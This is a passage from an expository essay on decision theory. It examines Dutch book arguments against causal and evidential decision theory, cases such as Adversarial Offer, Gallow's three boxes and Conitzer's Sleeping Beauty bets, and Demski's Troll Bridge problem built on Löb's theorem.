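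This fixes the arithmetic, but going right because of a ray may not count as selecting an option. Another commenter on Demski's 2020 argument made this point with a button that nobody would want to press. The agent might still press it during a seizure, so it buys insurance that pays out if it presses the button. When it decides not to press, a CDT agent as Demski describes it considers the insurance worthless and sells it. But deciding not to press a button doesn't prevent a seizure. Suppose seizures have a probability of 1% and the insurance pays 100. If the agent models its decision and its movement as separate variables, it knows that the insurance is still worth 1 after it has decided not to press, so it won't sell for 0.40.

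The same correction resolves the cosmic ray case. If the ray acts after the agent has decided, the agent's real options are to decide on left or to decide on right. A ray is equally likely in both cases, so the conditional and counterfactual expectations of deciding on right are both about −10, and there is no difference to exploit. An agent that has decided on left also keeps the repaired ticket, since a ray could still send it right. If the ray instead disrupts the agent's reasoning, the damaged agent may keep the ticket for no good reason, as in forced exploration. Appel suspected that the Dutch book worked against agents in Death in Damascus but not against every agent whose two expectations differ, and he seems to have been right about his own example.

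### Does buying the contract change the choice?

The general argument assumes that P(a) is the same before and after the agent buys B. A commenter objected that buying the contract might change what the agent does next, in which case the argument only limits how far apart the two expectations can be. Demski agreed that he was assuming it would not, and suggested making the bets very small, for instance by multiplying the payoff by 0.001.

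In Newcomb's problem, the size of the contract matters. Suppose an agent is 1% likely to take one box and buys the full contract, which pays U − 19,800 if it does. If the agent then comes to expect that it will take one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and the contract is worth $970,200 on the supposition that the agent takes one box. That is far more than it would get from the second box and from selling the contract. Taking one box and keeping the contract is therefore a stable and very profitable choice. A version of CDT that selects the best of several stable choices, such as the version Schwarz prefers, would select it.

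The agent can't escape this way if the contract is a thousandth of the size. Even if the agent is sure it will take one box, the contract is worth only $970.20, less than the $1,000 in the second box. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever it comes to believe, and sells the contract back. The contract is worth about $9.70 before the choice, so the bookmaker might sell it for $9.00 and buy it back for $4.50.

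Demski admits that small bets can still change a decision when two actions are exactly tied. Death in Damascus is such a case. We can check whether it matters by using the earlier contract, which pays 5 − U if the agent stays and which the agent can sell for 1. If q is the agent's current probability that Death is in Damascus, its options have these causal expectations, leaving out the 2 it has already paid:

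- stay and keep B: 5, because the contract makes up any difference between U and 5
- stay and sell B: 10(1 − q) + 1
- flee and keep B: 10q
- flee and sell B: 10q + 1

For any value of q, at least one of the selling options is worth 6 or more. Keeping B and staying is worth only 5, and keeping B and fleeing is always worse than selling B and fleeing. So the agent sells B however the purchase affects its expectations about itself.

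Demski also points out that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same idealisation. They ignore the possibility that accepting a bet against rain makes rain more likely. Some philosophers reply that bets on one's own actions are special and that ordinary probability theory may not apply to them. Demski prefers to say that it does, much as a voter can bet on an election. He borrows an argument about an imp that sits on the agent's shoulder and predicts the agent's actions without influencing them. The imp's probabilities should be coherent, so, the argument goes, the agent's should be too. The commenter replies that the imp never has to choose, so it never faces the bookmaker's second offer, and Demski accepts this. The imp argument therefore supports the price at which the agent buys B, but not the price at which it sells.

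Demski has to assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of betting are reasonable, because an agent with sufficiently strange counterfactuals could escape the Dutch book. It might believe that something terrible would happen if it bought the contract, and therefore refuse. But the same belief would protect an agent that gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, even though those probabilities are incoherent.

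### What the agent knows when it sells

A bookmaker with inside information can make money from a rational agent, so a proper Dutch book must not depend on such information. Demski's bookmaker uses only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which the agent is supposed to know too. In Damascus, Death makes the prediction, and the bookmaker need not know it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the same objection to their own Dutch book by having an outsider make the prediction, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer.

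Demski's answer assumes that the agent knows its own expectations. A similar assumption has caused trouble for Dutch book arguments about Reflection, the principle that an agent's credences should match its estimates of its future credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace the dispute over these arguments to agents that are uncertain of their own credences, and to whether we know that such agents reliably act on them. If a bookmaker understood an agent's counterfactual expectations better than the agent did, the complaint about inside information would have some force.

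One objection is that between the two offers the agent learns which action it is taking, and so has good reason to change its mind about B. Demski replies that the agent has observed nothing new, because considering each action in turn doesn't tell it which one it will take. He adds that learning wouldn't excuse the loss anyway. A reasonable person may sell a bet at a loss after bad news, but if they would do so whatever the news was, they shouldn't have bought it. The excuse seems even weaker in the Damascus example. An agent that learned it was staying would know that it was about to die and that B was about to pay 5, which would be a reason to keep the contract, yet the CDT agent sells it for 1.

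Demski's 2020 argument also partly answers his earlier doubt about dynamic consistency. He points out that EDT is dynamically consistent when payoffs depend only on the actions the agent actually takes, not on what it would have done in other situations. A later action then affects only the branch in which it occurs. Its contribution to the agent's earlier expected payoff is its later expected payoff multiplied by the probability of reaching that branch, so the agent ranks the later actions the same way at both times. This covers the original Newcomb problem, where a CDT agent would like to commit in advance to taking one box but, without such a commitment, takes both.

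Another reader objected that CDT tells an agent how to choose, not what to believe. That is a fair description of CDT, but it doesn't block the Dutch book, because selling B is also a choice. To escape, the agent would have to use causal expectations to choose between cities and conditional expectations to decide about bets. It would then need some way to tell the two kinds of decision apart, even though wanting to live and holding a ticket that pays out if you live give you much the same reasons to act.

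Causalists do better to dispute which beliefs the agent should use when it chooses. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, a reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer, Schwarz requires a choice to maximise expected utility by the agent's credences at the time of choice, not those it had before deliberating. An agent that has settled on staying in Damascus is sure that Death is there. Its causal expectation of staying is then 0, the same as its conditional expectation, so it won't sell B for 1. But it would now rather flee, so it can't rationally settle on staying. It can't rationally settle on fleeing either, so it can only remain undecided.

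The result depends on whether Death can foresee how the agent's indecision will end. If he can't, the agent has an even chance of surviving in either city, so both expectations are 5 and B is worth nothing. If he can, an agent that remains undecided is sure to die, yet each city still seems to offer it an even chance of survival. Schwarz says the parallel case in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He says he could understand the view that rationality then permits no option and forbids none. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* similarly suggested that a CDT agent might reconsider forever and never act.

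This defence avoids the Dutch book, since a theory that recommends nothing can't recommend a certain loss. But the man in Damascus still has to choose where to be tomorrow, and a causalist who uses this defence can't advise him.

### An agent that sees the second offer coming

The last objection is that an agent with foresight wouldn't buy a contract it would later sell at a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this problem for a simple scheme in which a buyer can reverse a purchase for a small fee. They cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed for it, and insist that a fair test must let the buyer know all the rules. Demski's 2020 argument doesn't meet this requirement as it stands.

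The device from the 2019 sketch, in which the bookmaker pays the agent for a promise whether or not it bought B, repairs the argument in Damascus. It also works in general. Suppose that the bookmaker pays d for the promise, and let V be the value of B before the choice. Looking ahead, the agent compares:

- refuse B, then make the promise: d − V
- buy B, then make the promise: −2d + V + d − V = −d

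Buying is better whenever V is greater than 2d. The bookmaker had already set the price to meet this condition, so the repair works at the original prices for every problem the general argument covers. An agent that understands the whole scheme buys the contract as insurance against its own later promise.

The purchase is therefore reasonable. An EDT agent would also make it if it expected to switch to counterfactual expectations when choosing. Oesterheld and Conitzer say the same about the first step of their Dutch book. If the agent makes a mistake, it is in how it values the promise during the choice.

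The repair still works only if the agent can't restrict its own future choices. In Damascus, an agent that could prevent itself from making the promise would expect to gain 0.5 instead of losing 1, so it would pay up to 1.5 for that ability. Humans often lack it, but a program that can rewrite its own code might well have it. This is a weak defence of CDT, though, because it relies on agents who follow CDT paying to stop themselves from following it.

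The agent also has to predict what it would do after refusing B, which it would consider a mistake. Schwarz warns that this backward reasoning is risky, because we can't assume that an agent would be rational later if it had been irrational earlier. So an agent could believe that if it refused B, it would refuse the promise too, and therefore see no point in buying insurance. But even the permissive theory lets it hold this belief only until it refuses B and finds itself making the promise anyway.

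## How else can causal decision theorists be made to lose money?

Demski's bookmaker has to trade with the agent twice, once before the agent chooses and once as it chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer need only a single sale to take a causal decision theorist's money. Causalists will find it harder to explain away an agent that hands over money it could have kept than to answer the earlier objections to CDT. They earn less in Newcomb's problem, but they can blame the predictor for leaving the opaque box empty, and they still get $1,000. Cases in which CDT merely gives odd advice have changed few minds. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, calls the dispute over these cases an impasse, because causalists distrust the intuitions that the cases rely on.

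### Two boxes at a dollar each

In Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no coin or other randomising device whose result she can't foresee.

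So whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3. It is worth $0.75 on average and costs $1, so his expected loss is $0.25. An EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed when he supposes that he buys one. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities, before he takes his own choice into account, that the seller predicted he would buy B1, B2 or nothing. B1 is full if she predicted either of the other two options, and the same goes for B2, so

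- P(B1 is full) = p₀ + p₂
- P(B2 is full) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two figures add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, $0.50 more than its price, so he buys a box whatever he believes about the prediction. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

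The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. By causal reasoning, one of the boxes is then worth at least $1.05 to the buyer. But the box he buys is full only 45% of the time, so it is worth about $0.945, and she makes five or six cents per sale on average.

This is a loss on average, and the two sides disagree about which averages matter, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. On Monday he sees this purchase as a future event that the seller has probably predicted, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it and pays $0.20 to avoid it. He could have kept all his money by refusing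 both offers. The example assumes only that he can't bind himself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday.

### Denying or accepting the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies for the causalist. One is to deny that anyone can predict him well enough. He would then have to be completely unpredictable, because any accuracy above one half is enough, and people generally aren't. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has read the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and it would be strange to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

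The buyer would gain at least $0.50 on average if he let a coin that the seller can't predict pick the box. But CDT gives him no reason to toss it, because the causal expectation of tossing is the average of the expectations for the two boxes, which is never higher than the expectation for the better one. He might toss the coin if the boxes were tied, but another CDT agent could break ties alphabetically, and the seller can try to prevent ties by always leaving an extra cent in B1. If she can see him toss the coin, she can also empty both boxes when he does. Tossing then causes a loss, so CDT rules it out and the buyer faces the original choice again.

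In Arif Ahmed's case Dicing with Death, suppose that the man in Damascus values survival at 10 and can pay 1 for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. Letting the coin choose the city is worth 5 − 1 = 4. By causal reasoning, one of the two cities is always worth at least 5, so he refuses the coin, and Death finds him. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by scrutinising the story's two unusual features, Death's predictive power and the coin for sale.

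Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such scenarios, so it is unfair to judge it by them. But Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's strengths. Even if the reply is right, anyone interested in predictable agents, such as computer programs, would still need a decision theory for them.

The causalist could instead accept the loss as a harmless kind of dynamic inconsistency, like a CDT agent's wish to commit to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines the agent. EDT has a similar problem when both boxes are transparent. Before looking, an EDT agent would pay to commit to taking one box, but once it has seen the contents it takes both. In each of these cases, an event explains the change of mind. The CDT agent loses causal influence over the contents when the predictor examines it, and the EDT agent's choice stops being evidence about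 the contents once it has seen them. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer changes his mind only because a future choice has become a present one. Even a causalist who sets aside all arguments about sequences of choices must explain the single sale on Tuesday.

### Repairing CDT

A fourth reply is to change CDT but keep its advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Requiring choices to be ratifiable doesn't help, because no option here is ratifiable. If the buyer has decided on B1, it is probably empty and B2 is probably full. If he has decided to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full. Tossing an unpredictable coin is ratifiable and profitable, but the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. A buyer who expected to toss the coin would then rather keep his dollar, so again nothing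 is ratifiable.

A ratificationist might complain that the seller should be allowed to predict only what the buyer does, not how he decides. This complaint has some mathematical support. If her prediction depended only on a finite number of samples of his behaviour, his expected payoffs would vary continuously with the odds he used, and some set of odds would always be ratifiable. But if the buyer is a program whose code the seller can read, she can tell that it calls a random number generator, and it is hard to see why she should ignore this.

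According to Schwarz, a CDT agent can't rationally settle on any option in this case. But he points out that if the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, while an EDT agent makes nothing.

The buyer could also evaluate whole plans. On Tuesday he would follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, and since buying nothing is better than paying to opt out, he would keep his $0.20. This does not help a buyer who faces only the Tuesday sale. It also makes his choices depend on when the planning starts. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday he would have wanted to commit to taking one box, so he takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, his planning would start on Saturday, and he would take both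 boxes.

Schwarz shows in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, using another variant of Newcomb's problem, that choosing whole plans can also cost an agent money. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and the transparent box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both or let a coin decide. It must then bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that makes one choice at a time, and picks the best stable option, takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, for $125. An agent that chooses a whole plan couldn't settle on that one, because with $100 in the box it would do better to take both boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which brings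 $75 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer seem more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. The buyer considers several probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Neither box is then worth $1, so he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because this is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. But he also turns down two complementary bets even though at least one of them is favourable on any single distribution, which some philosophers regard as irrational in itself.

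Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, proposes a simpler change for such cases. CDT advises against the safe option only if the agent is neutral about risk, so causalists can either adopt a risk-averse CDT or argue that choosing the safe option is a mistake because risk aversion is irrational. Risk aversion protects a buyer who sees an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. But a seller who is right 99% of the time can put $90 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make $0.10 on the average sale. The buyer then risks $1 for what he sees as at least an even chance of gaining $89, and he would refuse only if he were extremely risk-averse.

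The fifth reply is to give up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their scenario devastating for orthodox CDT, and note that EDT and other theories that recommend taking one box also recommend not buying the seller's boxes.

### Paying to switch

Ahmed constructed his own Dutch book, Psycho Insurance, which Schwarz examines in detail. An agent may press a button. Pressing it costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and wins $1 if she did not. Before learning the result, the agent may bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The agent trusts the predictor, so it will take the bet. If it has pressed the button, it loses $0.50 whatever she predicted, because −1 + 0.50 and 1 − 1.50 are both −0.50.

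Whether a CDT agent presses the button depends on the version of CDT. Let p be its probability that the predictor expected it to press. If it foresees that it will take the bet, its causal expectations are

- cdt(press) = −0.50
- cdt(don't press) = −1.50p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 2p

Pressing looks better if p is above 1/2, and leaning towards pressing raises p further. So an agent that starts out expecting to press has a reason to press, while one that starts out expecting not to press doesn't, and gains $0.50. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sorts versions of CDT by what they advise when each option looks better once the agent has chosen it. The advice of James Joyce's version depends on the agent's initial probabilities, so it can lead to the certain loss. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either option. Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson recommend the option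 with the better result when the prediction is correct, which here means not pressing. Schwarz also recommends not pressing, because it is the best stable choice, and considers the example a reason to prefer his version to more permissive ones.

Gallow's example in *Escaping the Cycle* is harder to avoid. There are three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time about which one the agent will end up with. The predictor leaves the predicted box empty, puts $100 in the next one and a bill for $100 in the one after that, with A coming after C. The agent picks a box. An assistant then offers to swap it for the next one, for a fee of $60.

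Suppose the agent picked A, and let a be the probability that it keeps A. Its causal expectation is 70a − 70 for keeping A and 70a − 60 for switching to B. Switching is $10 better for every value of a, so the agent pays to switch, and it would do the same if it had picked any other box. The final box is worth $0 on average, so the agent is $60 worse off than if it had chosen that box first and kept it. If the predictor never makes a mistake, the loss is certain.

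Staying undecided doesn't help the agent with this second choice, because switching looks better whatever it expects to do. Schwarz admits that the case looks more problematic than Adversarial Offer. Gallow still defends switching, and compares an agent that can't bind itself to a society in a tragedy of the commons, whose members each act rationally but together bring about their ruin. Schwarz replies that no such tragedy can arise among people who all want the same total, and the agent wants the same money at both stages. Schwarz blames the set-up, in which a CDT agent usually has a $100 bill that it can swap for an empty box, while an EDT agent has an empty box and could have had $100. That is accurate, but the predictor responds only to which box the agent will end up with, and a CDT agent would face the better options if it were going to keep its box.

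### Can EDT agents be exploited?

EDT agents also pay to avoid their own future choices. Gallow, drawing on work by Ian Wells, describes an agent that may take one of two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. If a predictor with 90% accuracy expected the agent to take box L, L contains $100 and box M contains $110. If she expected it to take M, L is empty and M contains $10. The EDT agent expects $90 from L and $20 from M. Oliver can see the contents and is willing to reveal them, but the agent knows that it would then take M. It would therefore let the organisers take $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet, since $90 − $60 is more than $20. Paying to avoid free and accurate information looks irrational, although Oliver still gets $30 on average, compared with $20 if a CDT agent listens and takes M.

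In Wells's own example, which Weatherson reports, the EDT agent does worse than a follower of any version of CDT because it pays to prevent a later choice that it will then regard as rational. Ahmed objects that the comparison is unfair, since the two agents have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one. Ahmed's objection would also weaken the opt-out version of Adversarial Offer, where the CDT agent pays on Monday because of what it knows about Tuesday, but it doesn't affect the sale of a single box.

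Weatherson adds a game that doesn't depend on differences in evidence. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon has predicted the agent's strategy but hasn't seen the coin. It hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed, choosing at random if the announcement gives it no information about the coin. The agent's payoffs are as follows:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
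|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Any agent says Up after heads. After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from saying Down, because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails. It expects an average of 34 from saying Up, because the demon will have foreseen that it always says Up and will guess at random. So it says Down, which reveals the coin, and it averages 42 across the game. Gallow's version of CDT says Up both times and averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. The EDT agent misses a gain, but nobody takes money from it. It would earn more on average than the CDT agent if the 400 payoff were less than 60, even though that payoff has no bearing on what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders can't use average earnings as an argument, not that EDT is false.

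EDT loses money in a betting example by Arntzenius, which Oesterheld and Conitzer list among EDT's dynamic inconsistencies. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether it will win. Either way, the Red Sox bet then looks better, since winning 2 beats winning 1 and losing 1 beats losing 2. So an EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox and loses 0.70 per game on average, when it could have gained 0.70 by always betting on the Yankees. The example works only if the agent has to bet, because otherwise it would decline whenever the predictor announced a loss.

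*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) gives a true Dutch book against EDT. It adapts the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin, and she never remembers an earlier awakening. In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

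| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | 42 − 20 = 22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | 2 × (33 − 24) = 18 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 21 to anyone, so she buys it. She then wakes in a white room. It is either Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. These three cases are equally likely, so the second coin landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3. A CDT agent values the new bet at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. An EDT agent takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way in a black room, so accepting is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 to her. She accepts, does the same in any black room, and loses 2 for certain.

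The white room misleads her by ruling out the case in which she wakes in a black room and then a grey one. That is the only case in which accepting in a black room costs her money, so her calculation includes the gains from black rooms but not the losses.

The argument assumes that a choice in one room is evidence about a choice in a room of another colour. An EDT agent could deny this, but Conitzer compares the denial to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and drawing no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. The argument still works if the agent is only 99% confident that the two choices match. It also works without memory loss, since two psychological twins, one in each room, who bet from a joint account lose in the same way. Conitzer accepts that the argument doesn't seem to apply where the agent's choice is evidence about a lesion or a prediction, so EDT's defenders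 could defend it only in those cases, if they can find a principled way to do so.

CDT agents can also be made to lose money in Sleeping Beauty problems. In the standard version, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and philosophers dispute whether her probability for heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book works against a CDT agent who answers 1/2, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives one against a CDT agent who answers 1/3, using a generalised version of the problem. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer 1/2 by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

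### Beyond physical causes

Adversarial Offer works against any agent that, like a CDT agent, holds the seller's prediction fixed when it supposes that it buys a box. An agent that uses logical counterfactuals doesn't hold the prediction fixed if the seller made it by running a copy of the agent's program. When the agent supposes that the program buys B1, it infers that the copy did too, so it doesn't buy the box. But if its counterfactuals link its choice only to those of exact copies, and the seller used a rough model that is right 75% of the time, the agent holds the prediction fixed and buys a box, as a CDT agent would.

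Demski's contract works against counterfactuals of any kind, but only for actions that the agent thinks it might take. This limit matters in Gallow's example when the agent is equally likely to start with each box and certain that it will then switch. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations are then both −$60 for each starting box and for switching. They differ only for keeping the box, where the counterfactual expectation is −$70 and the conditional expectation is $0, but the agent is certain that it won't keep the box. Demski's contract is therefore worthless to the agent, which still pays $60 for nothing.

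An agent can lose money even if its counterfactual and conditional expectations agree for every action. In Conitzer's white room, such an agent also values the bet at 4, so it buys the bet and loses 2. It would have refused on Sunday, when a policy of always accepting the later bet had an expected value of −3.

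## Why not simply use conditional expectations?

If an agent's counterfactual expectations have to equal its conditional expectations, it might as well calculate only the conditional ones and take the action with the highest edt(a). Demski thinks this would be a mistake, because such an agent can argue itself out of a good action with a circular proof. His example is the decision problem Troll Bridge, which rests on results by Eisenstat.

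### A proof against crossing

An agent can stay on its side of a river and get 0, or cross a bridge and get +10 if it arrives safely. A troll under the bridge has read the agent's code. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, from Demski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge*, the bad reason is faulty logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. It searches for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the best proven result. It can prove that staying yields 0, so it crosses if it finds a proof that crossing yields +10, and otherwise stays. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. An inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including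 that crossing yields +10, whether or not it was true.

The agent can prove that crossing would end badly, even though mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent and the troll therefore seems to pose no danger. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. According to the theorem, PA can prove a sentence S if it can prove that a proof of S would guarantee S.

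PA can prove that a proof of S would guarantee S only if it can also prove S. This is surprising, because we might expect PA to prove such a guarantee for every statement, but it follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA could prove that a proof of S would guarantee S, but couldn't prove S. Then we could add "S is false" to PA as an axiom without causing a contradiction. The enlarged system could prove that PA has no proof of S, since such a proof would make S true. But PA has no proof of S exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

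Now let E be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves E.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so only if it has found a proof that crossing yields +10.
3. PA then proves that crossing yields −10 and that it yields +10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't cross. But PA also proves that the agent's search finds the +10 proof, and hence that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
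4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves E, then E is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only reasoning available in PA, so PA proves this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

The agent therefore stays, certain that the bridge would have blown up. (Demski makes the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter noticed that this isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem.)

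One reader objected that step 1 supposes something absurd. Demski answered that logic allows any supposition, because conclusions drawn from it normally hold only under that supposition. Löb's theorem is unusual because it turns the conditional result of step 5 into the unconditional result of step 6.

### Is it wrong to stay?

Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski accepts that an agent acting only on proof can't be expected to cross. He objects that the agent is certain of the explosion when it should merely be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

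Eisenstat had made a similar complaint about his original example, which has no troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5. PA proves that the first action yields 0, although intuitively it would yield 10. The proof reasons backwards, from the action to the successful proof search that must have caused it. This is valid, but when we suppose an action to evaluate it, we normally hold its causes fixed. As a commenter on Demski's post pointed out, an onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion, but the agent is deciding whether to cross, not watching itself do it.

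The mistake is clearer in an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent follows EDT and gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. It also follows a chicken rule, so if it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses. The troll considers this a bad reason and blows up the bridge if the rule is what made the agent cross. The argument is now shorter:

1. Suppose that PA proves E, and that the agent crosses.
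2. If the agent gave crossing a positive probability, its conditional expectation for crossing was −10, which is worse than 0. It would then have stayed, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll blows up the bridge. So a proof of E would guarantee E, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E.

Intuitively, an agent that thought it had a 1% chance of crossing for a bad reason would expect 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8 from crossing. But once it has the proof, its conditional expectation is −10, whatever it believed before. Even if the explosion reduced the agent's payoff by only a millionth of a unit, the agent would be sure that crossing meant losing that millionth, so it would not cross and would miss out on the 10.

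This version assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from its axioms. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that standard theories of rational choice make the same assumption. Demski says the argument needs only that the agent believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Andrew Critch also proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only through proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. When the program meets a copy of itself, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Critch's theorem the proof exists if the search limit is large enough, and they cooperate. The same kind of circular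 reasoning keeps the agent off the bridge, so its usefulness here is a reason not to ban it outright.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". A fault inside the agent causes both the crossing and the explosion, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. He had often defended EDT in problems of this kind, but says those defences fail here. The tickle defence, for instance, works only if the agent can observe whatever inclines it to act. In Troll Bridge, the agent would have to establish that its own logic is sound, which Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving.

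He also compares the agent to a chess player who sees that endangering the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move is bad. A commenter objected that making a dumb-looking move can be real evidence that you will play badly afterwards. Demski agreed, but said this reasoning is mistaken when the move looks dumb only because you expect to play badly after it. He thinks the agent that can weigh risks makes this mistake, since it has no independent reason to think crossing is dumb.

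### Trolls that punish exploration

A troll can also stop an agent that never reasons about proofs. Consider a simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and sometimes tries actions at random. If the troll blows up the bridge each time the learner crosses at random, a learner that starts out pessimistic about crossing may never learn to cross. A learner that starts out expecting crossing to be good doesn't get stuck, because it crosses by choice, arrives safely and keeps crossing.

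In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, and we must still feel that it could cross safely. The exploration-punishing troll fails the first test. A harsher troll could also punish any crossing not backed by a record of safe crossings. No learner could build up such a record, so none would ever cross safely, and this troll passes the first test. But it fails the second, because staying away from a bridge that always explodes is sensible.

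Exploration doesn't help an agent that does reason about proofs. If the troll punishes random crossings as well as inconsistent logic, the argument still works, because an agent that had proved E would cross only at random or because its logic was inconsistent. Demski says that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, and then find the circular proof and stop crossing.

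An EDT agent needs the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid spurious proofs about the $5 and $10 bills, but the rule also gives the agent a bad reason for acting, which the troll punishes.

### Agreement in fact but not in hypotheticals

Demski proposes keeping the two expectations equal without calculating one from the other. They agree in the agent's actual situation but may differ inside a hypothetical. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations happen to be the same. The Dutch book contract is then worth nothing to the agent.

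To apply the circular argument to this agent, suppose that PA proves E. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is then −10, because conditional probabilities have to be consistent with proofs. But its counterfactual expectation, which it uses to choose, can stay at +10.

| | Actual situation | Supposing that PA proves E |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation of crossing | +10 | −10 |
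| Counterfactual expectation of crossing | +10 | +10 |
| What the agent does | Crosses | Crosses |
| Its reason | Crossing looks best | Crossing looks best |

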